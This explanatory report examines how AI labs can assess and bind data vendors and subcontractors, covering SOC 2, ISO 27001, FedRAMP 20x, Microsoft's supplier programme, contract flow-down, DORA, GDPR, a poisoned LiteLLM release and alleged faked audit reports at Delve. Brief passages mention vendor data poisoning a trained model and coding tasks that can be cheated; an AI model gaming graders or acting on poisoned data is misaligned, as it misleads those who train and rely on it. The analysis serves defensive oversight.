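In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers about software as a service, meaning programs that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet. He wrote that this model "is quietly enabling cyber attackers" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*). JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents since 2022, according to CPOstrategy's *JP Morgan open letter highlights security vulnerabilities of AI procurement* (2025).

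Opet's main technical concern was how these services connect to their customers' systems. Companies used to keep outside programs well away from their internal systems, but many modern services connect to them directly with a digital key. He gave the example of an AI calendar assistant with read-only access to a company's email. Anyone who breaks into the assistant can also read the email. The Fireworks breach eighteen months later was similar, because the intruder reached customers' digital keys.

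He asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products, and to show continuously that their controls work instead of relying on yearly compliance checks. CeFPro Connect reports that he also wanted better ways of authorising access and earlier detection of attacks. These requests are sensible, but the customer also decides how much access to give a calendar assistant.

The trade body techUK welcomed the letter. In its response, *Infrastructure for Trust*, Buckley (2025) says the letter requires suppliers to document their AI systems, including training data and fairness assessments. This seems to be a misreading, since the letter is about software security and does not list these requirements.

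An open letter doesn't bind anyone. JPMorganChase sets out its detailed demands for suppliers in a separate document, *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), which records a December 2025 update that left its structure unchanged.

JPMorgan can expect suppliers to listen because they want its business, but most banks have less influence. Banks have limited leverage over cloud providers and AI developers, according to the American Fintech Council's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). A lab's leverage also varies. It can probably dictate terms to a startup with three customers, but a lab that depends on Mercor may have to bargain more like a small bank does with its core provider.

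## How are cloud providers audited, and how do they audit their own suppliers?

Cloud companies usually hire one independent auditor and give the report to every customer that asks for it, normally under a confidentiality agreement, because separate customer inspections would be impractical. If a company had 5,000 business customers and each sent inspectors for two days a year, about 40 teams would be on the premises every working day. The company would have to keep each team away from the other customers' data, and most of the teams would ask the same questions.

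Some European banks run pooled audits, which also replace many inspections with one, but the banks choose the auditors and decide what to examine. With a shared report, the provider makes both choices and pays for the audit. The Journal of Accountancy explains that an auditor's report gives a customer useful information but doesn't relieve it of responsibility for the risk. American regulators apply the same principle to banks and their suppliers.

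### Inside a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 is one of a family of reports that accountants issue to help companies judge the risks of outsourcing, according to *System and Organization Controls*, an overview by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. SOC 1, in the same family, covers controls that affect customers' financial statements (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). A SOC 2 report always covers security. The provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*).

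The provider also chooses which part of its business the auditor examines. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) can apply to a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information. A data vendor could get a SOC 2 report that covers the website where its experts sign up but not the servers where it builds graders. A lab that asked only whether the vendor had a SOC 2 report would not learn that the servers were left out.

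Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, comes closest to the labs' worry about faulty graders. But it is optional, and an auditor would compare the system with what the vendor had promised about it. The auditor is an accountant, and is unlikely to spend a week testing whether the coding tasks can be cheated.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a vendor has a rule that it closes workers' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks on one date that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, which usually covers three months to a year, the auditor checks whether people followed it. The auditor might get a list of the 400 people who left during the period, pick 25, and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed.

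If two of the 25 accounts stayed open for a month, the auditor lists this in the report as an exception, often next to the vendor's explanation. The overall opinion can still be favourable if the auditor thinks other controls made up for the lapse, so a customer who reads only the opinion may not learn of the exception. The auditor may also miss such lapses, because if 20 of the 400 accounts had stayed open, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 27 per cent of the time.

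A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the provider leaves to others. *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*, a guide by the audit firm Linford & Co, gives the example of a program that lets customers add and remove their own users. The provider can't know when a customer's employee resigns, so the customer has to remove that person's access. A provider that rents space in a data centre relies on the data centre's owner for locks and guards. In many reports, the auditor doesn't test such subcontractors' controls.

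A lab should read this list before the favourable opinion. If a vendor's contractor works on the lab's own platform, the lab will almost certainly be responsible for limiting what the contractor's login can access. Weak limits of this kind were apparently the problem in the Claude Mythos Preview case, and a perfect SOC 2 report on the vendor would not have fixed them.

### ISO 27001

Certification to ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, covers a company's management system. The company has to identify its security risks, choose measures to address them, put people in charge, and keep checking and correcting the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 measures, and the company can leave out any it can show it doesn't need. An outside certification body reviews the documents, visits the company and issues a three-year certificate, then carries out a shorter audit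 in each year before the certificate expires.

The customer usually gets a certificate of a page or two naming the company, the standard and the activities covered. It doesn't list the auditor's tests or the faults they found, so a careful reader learns much more from a Type 2 report. The certificate is better suited to a buyer who wants to know whether a company has any organised way of dealing with security, which is a reasonable question to ask about a startup of fifteen people.

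Scope causes the same problem as in SOC 2. In its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), Microsoft tells companies that sell online software, "Please do not submit a datacenter certification." Presumably some had been submitting the certificate of the data centre they rented, which doesn't cover their own operations. Even a certificate with the right scope doesn't prevent a break-in. LiteLLM held security certificates arranged through the startup Delve, and attackers still stole its publishing passwords.

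### One assessment for the whole government

American federal agencies buy many of the same cloud services, and since 2011 FedRAMP has let them share assessments. Under the older process, known as Rev5, each service has an impact level based on how much harm a breach could do. The level is Low if the harm would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. The provider must then meet 156, 323 or 410 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security measures. (NIST drew the 110 requirements for defense contractors from the same catalogue.)

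The provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control, then pays an outside assessor to test the service. An agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate, and other agencies can rely on the same evidence when they make their own. Afterwards the provider scans its systems for known weaknesses every month, reports which ones it has not fixed, and has the assessor return each year.

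FedRAMP requires more than SOC 2, mainly because the government sets the list of controls. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its latest rules, also forbids an agency to impose extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. A similar rule would help data vendors that answer a different questionnaire for each lab, but nobody can impose one on rival labs.

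FedRAMP's older process was slow. Some providers waited more than a year, and the programme approved just over 350 services in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). It had to move nearly all its staff onto the backlog. By September 2025 it had cleared the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days, but providers still had to write and maintain all the documents.

### FedRAMP 20x replaces documents with data

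FedRAMP announced a new process, 20x, in March 2025 and opened it beyond its pilot projects in the summer of 2026. According to *FedRAMP 20x*, a guide by the assessment firm A-LIGN, providers under 20x show that they meet Key Security Indicators, which are security results that an assessor can measure. This replaces writing a description of how they meet each control.

For example, a provider might write a short program that searches its cloud account every night for administrators who can log in with only a password. The program saves the number and the date in a file that other programs can read. FedRAMP says every 20x package will contain machine-readable data of this kind, including later reports on vulnerabilities and important changes. A customer could then see that there were no such administrators on most nights but four on one night in May.

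Scale AI had documents that anyone with the link could open. A nightly program that lists such files would have found them on its first run. A Type 2 auditor who sampled 25 files might have missed them all, and would not have checked again for a year.

Some indicators are harder to automate. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to keep reviewing whether its security training is effective. Software can count how many people finished the course, but it can't easily measure whether they would now recognise a fraudulent email.

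The automatic checks can also be wrong, much as graders can. A check that covers only one of a company's two cloud accounts will report a pass even if the other is unsecured. FedRAMP found in its second pilot that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what counts as a failure and an assessor had reviewed the checks' code. It also found that assessors needed more guidance.

Under the 2026 rules, providers must supply data in a format that a computer can validate. Validation catches a missing field but not a false number, so FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider responsible for accuracy, even if it paid an assessor or consultant to prepare the material. Independent assessors still examine each service every year. From 1 January 2027 they must cover every indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

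Under the new rules, FedRAMP issues a "certification", a term meant to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorization, and the Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Class A is a new entry level for providers that plan to move up. A provider can use an existing SOC 2 Type 2 report to enter Class A and doesn't need an agency sponsor.

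In late October 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) counted seven Class A certifications in early November, and no full ones in Class B or D. OpenAI's ChatGPT was among about 14 products with a Class C certification from the pilot. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this.

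FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027 and ends new Rev5 applications on 11 June. Providers must adopt the rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. Existing Rev5 approvals should end by late 2028, according to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*. FedRAMP is still working out how 20x will handle the most sensitive systems and published proposals for a Class D pilot in September and October.

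AI labs could easily copy two smaller changes. Since November, each product's page in FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed the outside services the product depends on and shown which of them FedRAMP has certified, according to FedRAMP. FedRAMP also runs a quarterly test of the email addresses that providers must keep for urgent security messages. A lab could send each of its vendors a test message on a Saturday night to see who replies, which would cost almost nothing and give the lab information that a certificate can't.

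The labs' own certifications provide little information about their data vendors. An assessor looks mainly at systems that handle government information or could endanger it. A company that wrote tasks for training ChatGPT two years ago probably never handled government information, so the assessment is unlikely to include it, even though the company's graders helped determine how ChatGPT behaves.

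### How Microsoft sorts its suppliers

Cloud companies must also check their own suppliers. Microsoft's programme covers every supplier worldwide whose work for the company involves handling personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or using AI systems. New suppliers can't start work until they have completed the required steps, according to the programme's public page, *SSPA*.

Each supplier fills in a profile for Microsoft describing the data it wants to handle, where it will handle it and whether it will use subcontractors. The answers determine its obligations. A supplier could understate its work to avoid an outside assessment, but Microsoft's purchasing software would then block orders for anything it had left out. Overstating the work means paying for extra checks, so suppliers have a reason to answer accurately. The block works only if Microsoft's own staff describe each job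 correctly.

Every supplier must then declare each year that it meets the requirements that apply to it. It has 90 days to do so, with no extensions. If it misses the deadline, its status turns from green to red and it can't receive new orders that fall under the programme. Microsoft can also ask for evidence, and failing to provide it can now turn a supplier red too, according to *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) by Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments.

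Under the 2026 rules, these suppliers would get different treatment:

| Supplier | Yearly declaration | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts work only inside Microsoft's or its customers' systems | Yes | None |
| A startup keeps ordinary confidential files on its own systems and uses no subcontractors | Yes | None |
| The same startup holds details of Microsoft products in development | Yes | An assessment or ISO 27001 |
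| A vendor shares confidential files with freelancers on its own platform | Yes | An assessment or ISO 27001 |
| The same vendor also handles personal data on Microsoft's behalf | Yes | An assessment, or certificates for both security and privacy |
| A vendor handles personal data for purposes it decides itself | Yes | None |
| Any of these also supplies an AI system | Yes, with an AI section | An assessment of the AI section or ISO 42001, plus anything required above |

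Microsoft counts freelancers as subcontractors, which it considers high risk. A company organised like Mercor would therefore normally need outside evidence if its experts used non-Microsoft systems to work on Microsoft's confidential files.

The row about a vendor that decides its own purposes for using personal data looks odd. Such a vendor can use subcontractors and hold highly confidential files without an outside assessment, while a vendor that does the same work without personal data needs one. Privacy law makes the first vendor directly responsible for the personal data, which may explain the lighter treatment, but that responsibility doesn't protect Microsoft's secrets. Microsoft can still order an assessment of any supplier, for instance after a breach.

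Experts who work only inside Microsoft's systems also face light checks. This is reasonable because Microsoft can monitor its own network and doesn't need an auditor to inspect someone else's. Microsoft's *Supplier management overview* says customer data handled by contract staff stays on Microsoft's systems, under its supervision. The staff still have Microsoft logins, though, so the approach is safe only if Microsoft limits what each login can access.

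### What the assessor checks

A supplier that needs an assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) instructs assessors to check whether the supplier's declaration is accurate, not to decide which requirements apply. If the supplier has marked a requirement as irrelevant, the assessor compares that answer with the supplier's contracts and orders.

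Microsoft requires the supplier to fix every failure before submitting the assessor's letter, whereas a SOC 2 report can list exceptions and leave the customer to decide how much they matter. The assessor must still note any discrepancies in a remarks column, so that Microsoft can distinguish suppliers that passed easily from those that fixed many faults shortly beforehand.

Microsoft (2026) lists 63 requirements for suppliers, 18 of which concern security. Suppliers must scan for vulnerabilities every month, close departing workers' accounts within 48 hours and keep passwords and keys out of their source code. A valid ISO 27001 certificate can replace the whole security section, although that standard lets a company choose many of its own measures.

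One Microsoft requirement is meant to catch impostors who get remote jobs under false names. The supplier must check by voice and appearance that the person it interviewed is the person it hired and sent to work for Microsoft. The worker's address must be a real home and match both their bank details and the delivery address for any computer. A Microsoft employee must also hold regular live video calls with the worker. Data vendors that recruit thousands of experts online have good reason to run similar checks, but the rule is about employees placed at Microsoft and may not cover freelancers.

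The requirements only partly cover data corruption. Microsoft defines a data incident to include the alteration of its confidential data, so a supplier would have to report it if an intruder edited a confidential grader. The supplier must tell Microsoft as soon as it can, and within any deadline set by a contract or privacy law, and may have to hand over computers for examination.

The rule on quality is much narrower, because it requires accuracy only for personal data. A supplier would break it by recording the wrong phone number for a Microsoft customer, but not by delivering a grader that marks wrong answers as right, although that may breach its contract.

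### What Microsoft asks about AI

In October 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* described the first version of Microsoft's AI section, which had 18 requirements. The current version has 13 and applies to suppliers that develop, install or run AI systems for Microsoft. They must assess risks, keep monitoring their systems, describe how often the systems make errors, and have a plan for returning to an earlier version. They must also record what they have done about known attacks such as data poisoning, and they should be open about their training data.

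Schellman reports that the 2026 revision no longer requires suppliers to red-team their own AI systems before release and fix the weaknesses they find, though Microsoft's document still defines red-teaming. The other cuts mostly merged overlapping requirements, but this one removed the part of the section most likely to reveal faults the supplier didn't already know about.

A data vendor might not come under the AI section. Microsoft defines an AI system as one that uses a model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a file of expert-written answers doesn't do that. A vendor that used a chatbot to grade those answers would probably be covered, as would an environment provider whose simulated customers were language models. Even then, the poisoning requirement covers attacks on the supplier's own AI system, not the risk that the supplier's data could poison a model that Microsoft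 trains.

### A shorter checklist and a longer one

Google helped write a much shorter set of terms, the Minimum Viable Secure Product, and published it with Salesforce, Okta and Slack in 2021. Buyers can use this free checklist to screen companies that sell them software or outsourced services. To meet it, suppliers must commission an outside penetration test every year, let customers run their own security tests and report a breach within 72 hours.

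Some of the requirements in Google's checklist are stricter than Microsoft's general requirements. Microsoft asks for an annual risk assessment and monthly scans, but it doesn't require every supplier to hire penetration testers, and it leaves any reporting deadline in hours to the contract. Google's checklist has no system for collecting declarations from suppliers or blocking orders to them, so a buyer has to write the checklist into a contract and then check whether the supplier complies. The checklist also doesn't cover the accuracy of training data.

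The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, covers training data more directly. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, has 243 controls in 18 areas. The controls include recording where data came from, checking it for tampering, and preventing and detecting poisoning. STAR for AI, a related scheme, lets companies publish their answers about these controls in an open registry. The first level requires a self-assessment, and the second also requires an ISO 42001 certificate, which covers how the company manages AI.

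A lab could use these controls as a starting point for a contract, because they include the danger that Microsoft's requirements leave out. The lab would have to add tests, since a vendor can truthfully declare that it has a process for detecting poisoned data even if the process catches very little. The matrix divides responsibility among cloud providers, model developers, the companies that build services and applications on their models, and customers. It has no separate role for a company that sells training data, so a lab that adopts it will have to decide which of its own duties to pass on to the vendor.

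## How do a customer's requirements reach subcontractors?

A contract normally binds only the people and companies that sign it. Suppose a lab hires a data vendor to have nurses rate its model's answers to medical questions against the lab's rubric, and the vendor finds the nurses through a staffing platform. If a nurse posts the rubric online, the lab may have a claim against the vendor under their contract. The lab usually has no contract with the platform or the nurse, so it would need another legal ground to sue them, such as misuse of trade secrets.

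Subcontractors can also lack direct recourse against the customer. The defense company Mercury Systems' standard supplier terms, *Flowdown Provisions for Commercial Items (FAR Part 12)*, give suppliers "no right of direct action against the U.S Government", so a supplier with a complaint has to take it to Mercury.

A customer can gain some rights against a subcontractor by getting its supplier to name it in the subcontract. In its terms for one government job, the shipping company Crowley (2024) gives the final customer all the rights and remedies that Crowley has against the seller. A lab could ask its vendor to put a similar sentence in its contract with the staffing platform. Courts in many countries will enforce a term like this, but the lab still depends on the vendor to include it.

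### Clauses that copy themselves

The main defense clause on sensitive unclassified information is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). A contractor must copy it, "without alteration, except to identify the parties", into every subcontract that will involve the protected information or certain support that the Pentagon considers critical to a military operation. The clause includes this requirement, so each subcontractor must do the same with its own subcontractors, through any number of tiers, as long as the work involves such information or support.

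The contractor decides whether the information still needs protection when it reaches a subcontractor, and consults the Pentagon if necessary. A data vendor would face the same decision if it turned a lab's confidential rubric into a one-page guide for nurses. If the vendor decided the guide was no longer confidential, it would leave the protection clause out of the nurses' contracts, and the lab might never know.

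A subcontractor that discovers a break-in reports it directly to the Pentagon, then gives the report's number to the company above it. That company then knows there was an incident, but not what happened. This suits the Pentagon, which sees every report. A lab that copied the clause would want subcontractors to report directly to it as well, because a warning passed through the platform and then the vendor could arrive late or softened.

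The CMMC clause, *252.204-7021 Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), requires a contractor to ensure that a subcontractor has a current CMMC status at the right level before awarding the subcontract, and that the subcontractor reaffirms its compliance every year. The level depends on the information the subcontractor will handle, and the requirement applies "throughout the supply chain at all tiers", according to the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 170.23*. During the CMMC pause, however, agencies may require only self-assessments, as Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* explains, so the contractor may only be confirming that the subcontractor has assessed itself.

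Neither clause determines who pays if a subcontractor fails, so companies settle this in their own terms. Bally Ribbon Mills' *U.S. Government Provisions and Clauses for Orders under U.S. Government Contracts* requires suppliers to put the government's clauses into each lower subcontract and to indemnify the company for certain losses. Under the same terms, a clause that the law makes mandatory applies even if Bally left it off the list. But no law requires an AI lab's security clauses, so if a vendor forgets to copy one into its contract with a platform, the platform doesn't have that duty.

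Copied clauses are also hard to update. When the Pentagon wrote the CMMC rule, it noted that both sides would have to negotiate and agree to add the requirements to an existing contract (Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024)). A lab that wanted to add a rule about training data partway through a contract would have to negotiate with its vendor, which would then have to negotiate with the platform.

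Mercury avoids some of this work by stating that if a clause in its terms differs from the version in the higher-tier contract, the higher-tier version applies. This also helps when the government renumbers its clauses, as it recently did with the one on basic safeguards, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. Mercury's list uses the old number. A lab could similarly make the latest version of its security rules apply automatically at every tier, though a careful subcontractor would object to agreeing in advance to rules it hasn't seen.

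### A bank's right to object

A European financial firm must decide, before signing with a supplier, whether the supplier may subcontract technology services that support a critical or important function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which fills in the details of DORA, lets the firm agree only if ten conditions hold. For example, the supplier must be able to identify all the subcontractors that support the function, and each subcontractor must give the firm and its regulators the same inspection rights as the supplier does.

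The supplier must then warn the bank before any material change. Suppose the contract requires 30 days' notice and the supplier tells the bank on 1 March that it will move the bank's records to a new hosting company. The bank has until 31 March to assess the new host. If it approves or stays silent, the move can go ahead. If it objects and the supplier moves the records anyway, the bank can end the contract, provided it negotiated that right.

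The supplier must monitor its subcontractors, and the contract must make the supplier responsible for the services they provide. The regulation doesn't set how much the supplier would owe the bank after a failure, so the contract has to. The bank remains answerable to its regulators even if it relied on the supplier's assessment of a subcontractor.

An article in an earlier draft went further, requiring contracts to let a bank monitor the whole chain and see the documents between its supplier and the subcontractors, according to Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*. The ESAs (2025), the three EU financial authorities that wrote the draft, said the Commission had the article removed because it went beyond what DORA allowed them to regulate.

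Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the decision was generally welcome as practical, but asked how it would affect banks' rights to audit subcontractors. Those rights remain in the final text. The deletion may also matter less than it seems, because the draft already let a bank rely on its supplier's information where appropriate, according to Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*. Banks must still have the staff and expertise to monitor the risks of subcontracted services, and must repeat much of their risk assessment from time to time.

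### Full liability for personal data

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the nurses in the example rate real conversations that identify users, the lab is probably the controller and the vendor its processor.

Under Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the vendor needs the lab's written authorisation before it lets another processor handle the conversations. The vendor must impose "the same data protection obligations" on that company by contract. If that company breaches them, the vendor remains "fully liable" to the lab.

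The authorisation can be specific or general. With specific authorisation, the lab approves each subcontractor by name, and a request it doesn't answer in time counts as refused. With general authorisation, the vendor must give the lab a chance to object before adding a subcontractor, but can go ahead if the lab doesn't reply. *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explains these rules. A lab that is likely to miss emails from its vendors would be safer with specific authorisation.

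The board also concluded that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor at every tier readily available, however low the risk. The controller needs these details to react quickly to a breach anywhere in the chain, and to reach a processor directly if the company above it goes bankrupt or stops answering.

The controller must also verify that each processor offers sufficient guarantees, and must check more thoroughly if the processing is risky. It can build on information from its direct processor and doesn't have to collect every lower contract routinely. A lab could therefore comply without reading the vendor's contract with the platform, which might omit many of the duties. A lawyer could read a few of these contracts in an afternoon.

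Because the vendor is fully liable, the lab doesn't have to pursue the platform or the nurse. But full liability doesn't require the vendor to indemnify the lab, as JD Supra's *GDPR's Most Frequently Asked Questions* points out, so a lab that wants the vendor to cover its legal bills as they arise has to negotiate for that.

The GDPR leaves out much of what a lab cares about. A rubric, however valuable, normally contains no personal data. The nurse's identity documents are personal data, but the vendor or the platform probably decides why to collect them and is then the controller, so the lab has no powers over them under Article 28. The nurse has some rights over them if the GDPR covers her data. The EU's highest court has ruled that people can normally insist on the names of those who received their data, not just a description such as "business partners".

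### Audit reports that leave subcontractors out

A SOC 2 report can show whether the auditor tested a subcontractor's controls, but it imposes no duties on the subcontractor. The company under audit chooses between two methods, according to AICPA guidance in a written statement on the U.S. Department of Labor's website. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's relevant controls along with the company's own. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does, but the auditor does not test the subcontractor's controls.

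A carve-out report must also list the kinds of controls the company expects the subcontractor to have, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. For instance, a vendor may state in its report that it expects its cloud host to restrict entry to the server rooms. A hurried reader could easily mistake this expectation for a control the auditor confirmed.

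Schellman advises using the carve-out method when a company can't be sure that its subcontractor will cooperate fully with the audit. This is practical, because an auditor can't test a company that refuses access, but the report may then leave out the subcontractors least willing to be examined.

The subcontractor may have its own report. Schellman suggests checking whether its auditor gave a clean opinion, whether any exceptions affect the service, and whether the company that hired it is doing what the subcontractor leaves to its customers. That report may also carve out the subcontractor's own subcontractors, so a lab that wanted to follow its rubric from the vendor to the cloud host to the building's owner could need three reports. If the vendor's report covers January to December and the host's ends in September, the last three months at the host remain untested.

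The AICPA guidance also describes a separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. For this examination, management is responsible for all the controls in the programme, including those that another company performs, and must describe them all. A lab could ask its most important vendors for one, but neither type of report would give it a claim for compensation if a subcontractor failed.

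### From the lab to the nurse's laptop

A lab could borrow all four methods for its own contracts. They would reach different parts of the chain, assuming the lab kept each method's usual limits:

| Link in the chain | Copied clause | Notice and objection | GDPR duties | SOC 2 report on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Applies directly | Must warn the lab of changes below it | Apply if it handles personal data for the lab | Covers the part of the business the vendor chose |
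| Staffing platform | Applies if the platform handles the lab's information and the vendor copied the clause | Lab can object before the platform starts | Apply if it handles that personal data | Covers the platform only if the vendor includes it |
| Nurse at home | Possible on paper, but she can't meet a company's security standard | Impractical for each person | At least a duty of confidentiality | May cover her account, probably not her laptop |
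| Cloud provider | Works only if the provider accepts the terms | Lab can object to a new provider | Apply if it stores the personal data | Often carves the provider out |
| Authors of free software | No contract to copy it into | No duty to warn anyone | Don't apply, because the authors never handle the data | May cover how the vendor installs updates |

Whether a clause covers the staffing platform can depend on how its trigger is worded. The main defense clause applies if the subcontract's performance "will involve" protected information, while the CMMC clause applies if the subcontract will require the subcontractor to process, store or transmit it. A platform that only introduces nurses to the vendor might fall under the first wording but not the second. If a lab used the second wording and the nurse's only contract was with the platform, the lab's requirements might not reach the nurse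 who reads its rubric.

The nurse is the hardest person to cover, because a lab can't reasonably impose the 110 defense requirements on someone working at home. The lab could instead keep its files off her laptop by having her read the rubric and enter her ratings through a browser, on a system that the lab or vendor controls. Most of the security duties then stay with a company that can meet them. She could still photograph the screen, so she needs to promise confidentiality, and the vendor needs to limit how much of the project any one nurse can open.

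Under the main defense clause, a contractor must "require and ensure" that its cloud provider meets the Pentagon's security and incident rules. A fifteen-person startup can't make a large cloud company sign anything, so it has to choose a service whose standard terms already include those duties, and it may have to pay more for it.

### Free software has no supply contract

Mercor installed the free version of LiteLLM without hiring its maintainers. Free software comes with a licence, which gives permission to use the code and typically disclaims any promise that it works. No clause in a lab's contract with Mercor could have bound LiteLLM's maintainers or those of Trivy, the scanner through which the attackers got into LiteLLM.

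Buying a supplier's product does not necessarily bind the supplier to the customer's requirements. The CMMC clause excludes commercially available off-the-shelf products, so a contractor that buys an ordinary software package doesn't have to pass the clause on to the seller. The seller also may never handle the protected information if its program runs entirely on the contractor's machines.

The lab can put duties on the vendor instead, starting with providing a list of its software components, often called a software bill of materials. The list should include the packages that other packages bring in, because the vendor's engineers may not know they are there. On 24 March, a lab could have searched such lists for the two poisoned versions of LiteLLM in minutes, but only if the lists had come from the vendor's machines that day. PyPI blocked the poisoned versions within about two and a half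 hours, and a list from January would have shown an older, harmless version. Mercor's list would not have revealed the problem with Trivy either, because Trivy ran in LiteLLM's build system and was not part of the product.

The lab can also require the vendor to pin its packages to specific versions. Each pin should include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If an attacker swaps the file but keeps the version number, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. Pinning protects the vendor from newly poisoned releases but can leave known flaws unpatched, so the contract also needs a deadline for installing security fixes.

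Short-lived credentials limit the damage if malware gets in anyway. Mercor's intruder had up to six days, but a stolen key that expires after an hour won't work the next morning. Malware that is still running can steal each new key, so the vendor also has to find and remove it. The lab doesn't need a contract clause to set short lifetimes for keys to its own systems, because it issues those keys itself.

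A contract could also extend the GDPR's idea of full liability to software, making the vendor answerable for free components as if it had written them. Vendors would resist this or charge for it, since even a careful company can't inspect every line of code it installs. A more modest term would make the vendor liable for failing to pin versions or replace exposed keys, which it can control.

### How well does flow-down work?

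Even defense contractors that work directly for the government have a poor record of compliance, as MORSECORP's failure to check its email host and the inspector general's review of ten contractors showed. Those cases concern the contractors' own compliance more than their subcontractors', but a company that ignores a clause in its own contract is unlikely to enforce it carefully on its subcontractors.

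European regulators also doubt how much customers can learn about subcontractors. The Commission's regulation refers to gaps in the information suppliers provide and to banks' "limited ability" to get information from subcontractors. In 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, Denmark's data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every processor in the chain or only the first line of subcontractors. If a regulator was unsure, many companies had presumably been checking only the first line.

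Companies also pass down too many requirements, as when prime contractors demanded Level 2 of CMMC from small subcontractors just in case. This is rational for the prime, because the extra demand costs it very little and protects it if the work changes, but the small firm has to pay for compliance. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that complying would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. According to Byte Back (2026), the Pentagon relies on Small Business Administration data for its claim that such costs drove firms out of defense work.

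These costs are a good argument against copying every clause to every supplier, but a weaker one against flow-down itself, because both defense clauses apply only to subcontractors that receive the information. Under another defense clause, DFARS's *252.244-7000 Subcontracts for Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023), a contractor subcontracting for commercial products or services doesn't have to pass down a clause from the Pentagon's supplement unless that clause requires it, and may add only the few others it needs to meet its own obligations. A lab could put a similar limit in its contracts to stop a vendor from protecting itself by sending the lab's whole security manual to a three-person firm that translates instructions.

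An indemnity from a small firm is also worth only what the firm or its insurer can pay. If an uninsured translation firm with $200,000 in the bank causes a $20 million loss, its indemnity will recover about 1 per cent of the loss. Demanding an indemnity may also drive away a cautious firm and leave the vendor with one that signs without reading the contract. The lab would do better to hold the vendor liable and let the vendor decide whether a subcontractor is worth the risk.

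## When have certificates and audits failed?

Customers usually rely on a certificate, an audit report or an official approval to tell whether a supplier keeps its promises. All three have sometimes failed, and not only because of fraud. In some of the best-documented cases, even an honest assessor would have tested the wrong thing, or reviewers approved the supplier despite knowing that information was missing.

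### Delve's matching reports

Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar evidence of security. It quickly reached a valuation of $300 million (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve of faking the evidence, citing a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports and the experience of several clients (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

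DeepDelver alleges that Delve's template supplied nearly everything in a SOC 2 report, including the tests and conclusions that the auditor is supposed to write. The client added only a signature, a few paragraphs about itself, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. Some drafts already contained the test results and the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied its parts. In one row of the spreadsheet, apparently a trial run, someone had typed "g" in almost every field, and the resulting document still included an independent auditor's report.

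The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. The test results were also the same, which is harder to explain innocently than shared descriptions. According to all 259 Type 2 reports, the client had no security incidents during the audit period, and the same word was missing from that sentence in each one. Supposedly, none of the 259 clients lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff during that period either. Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a staff change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

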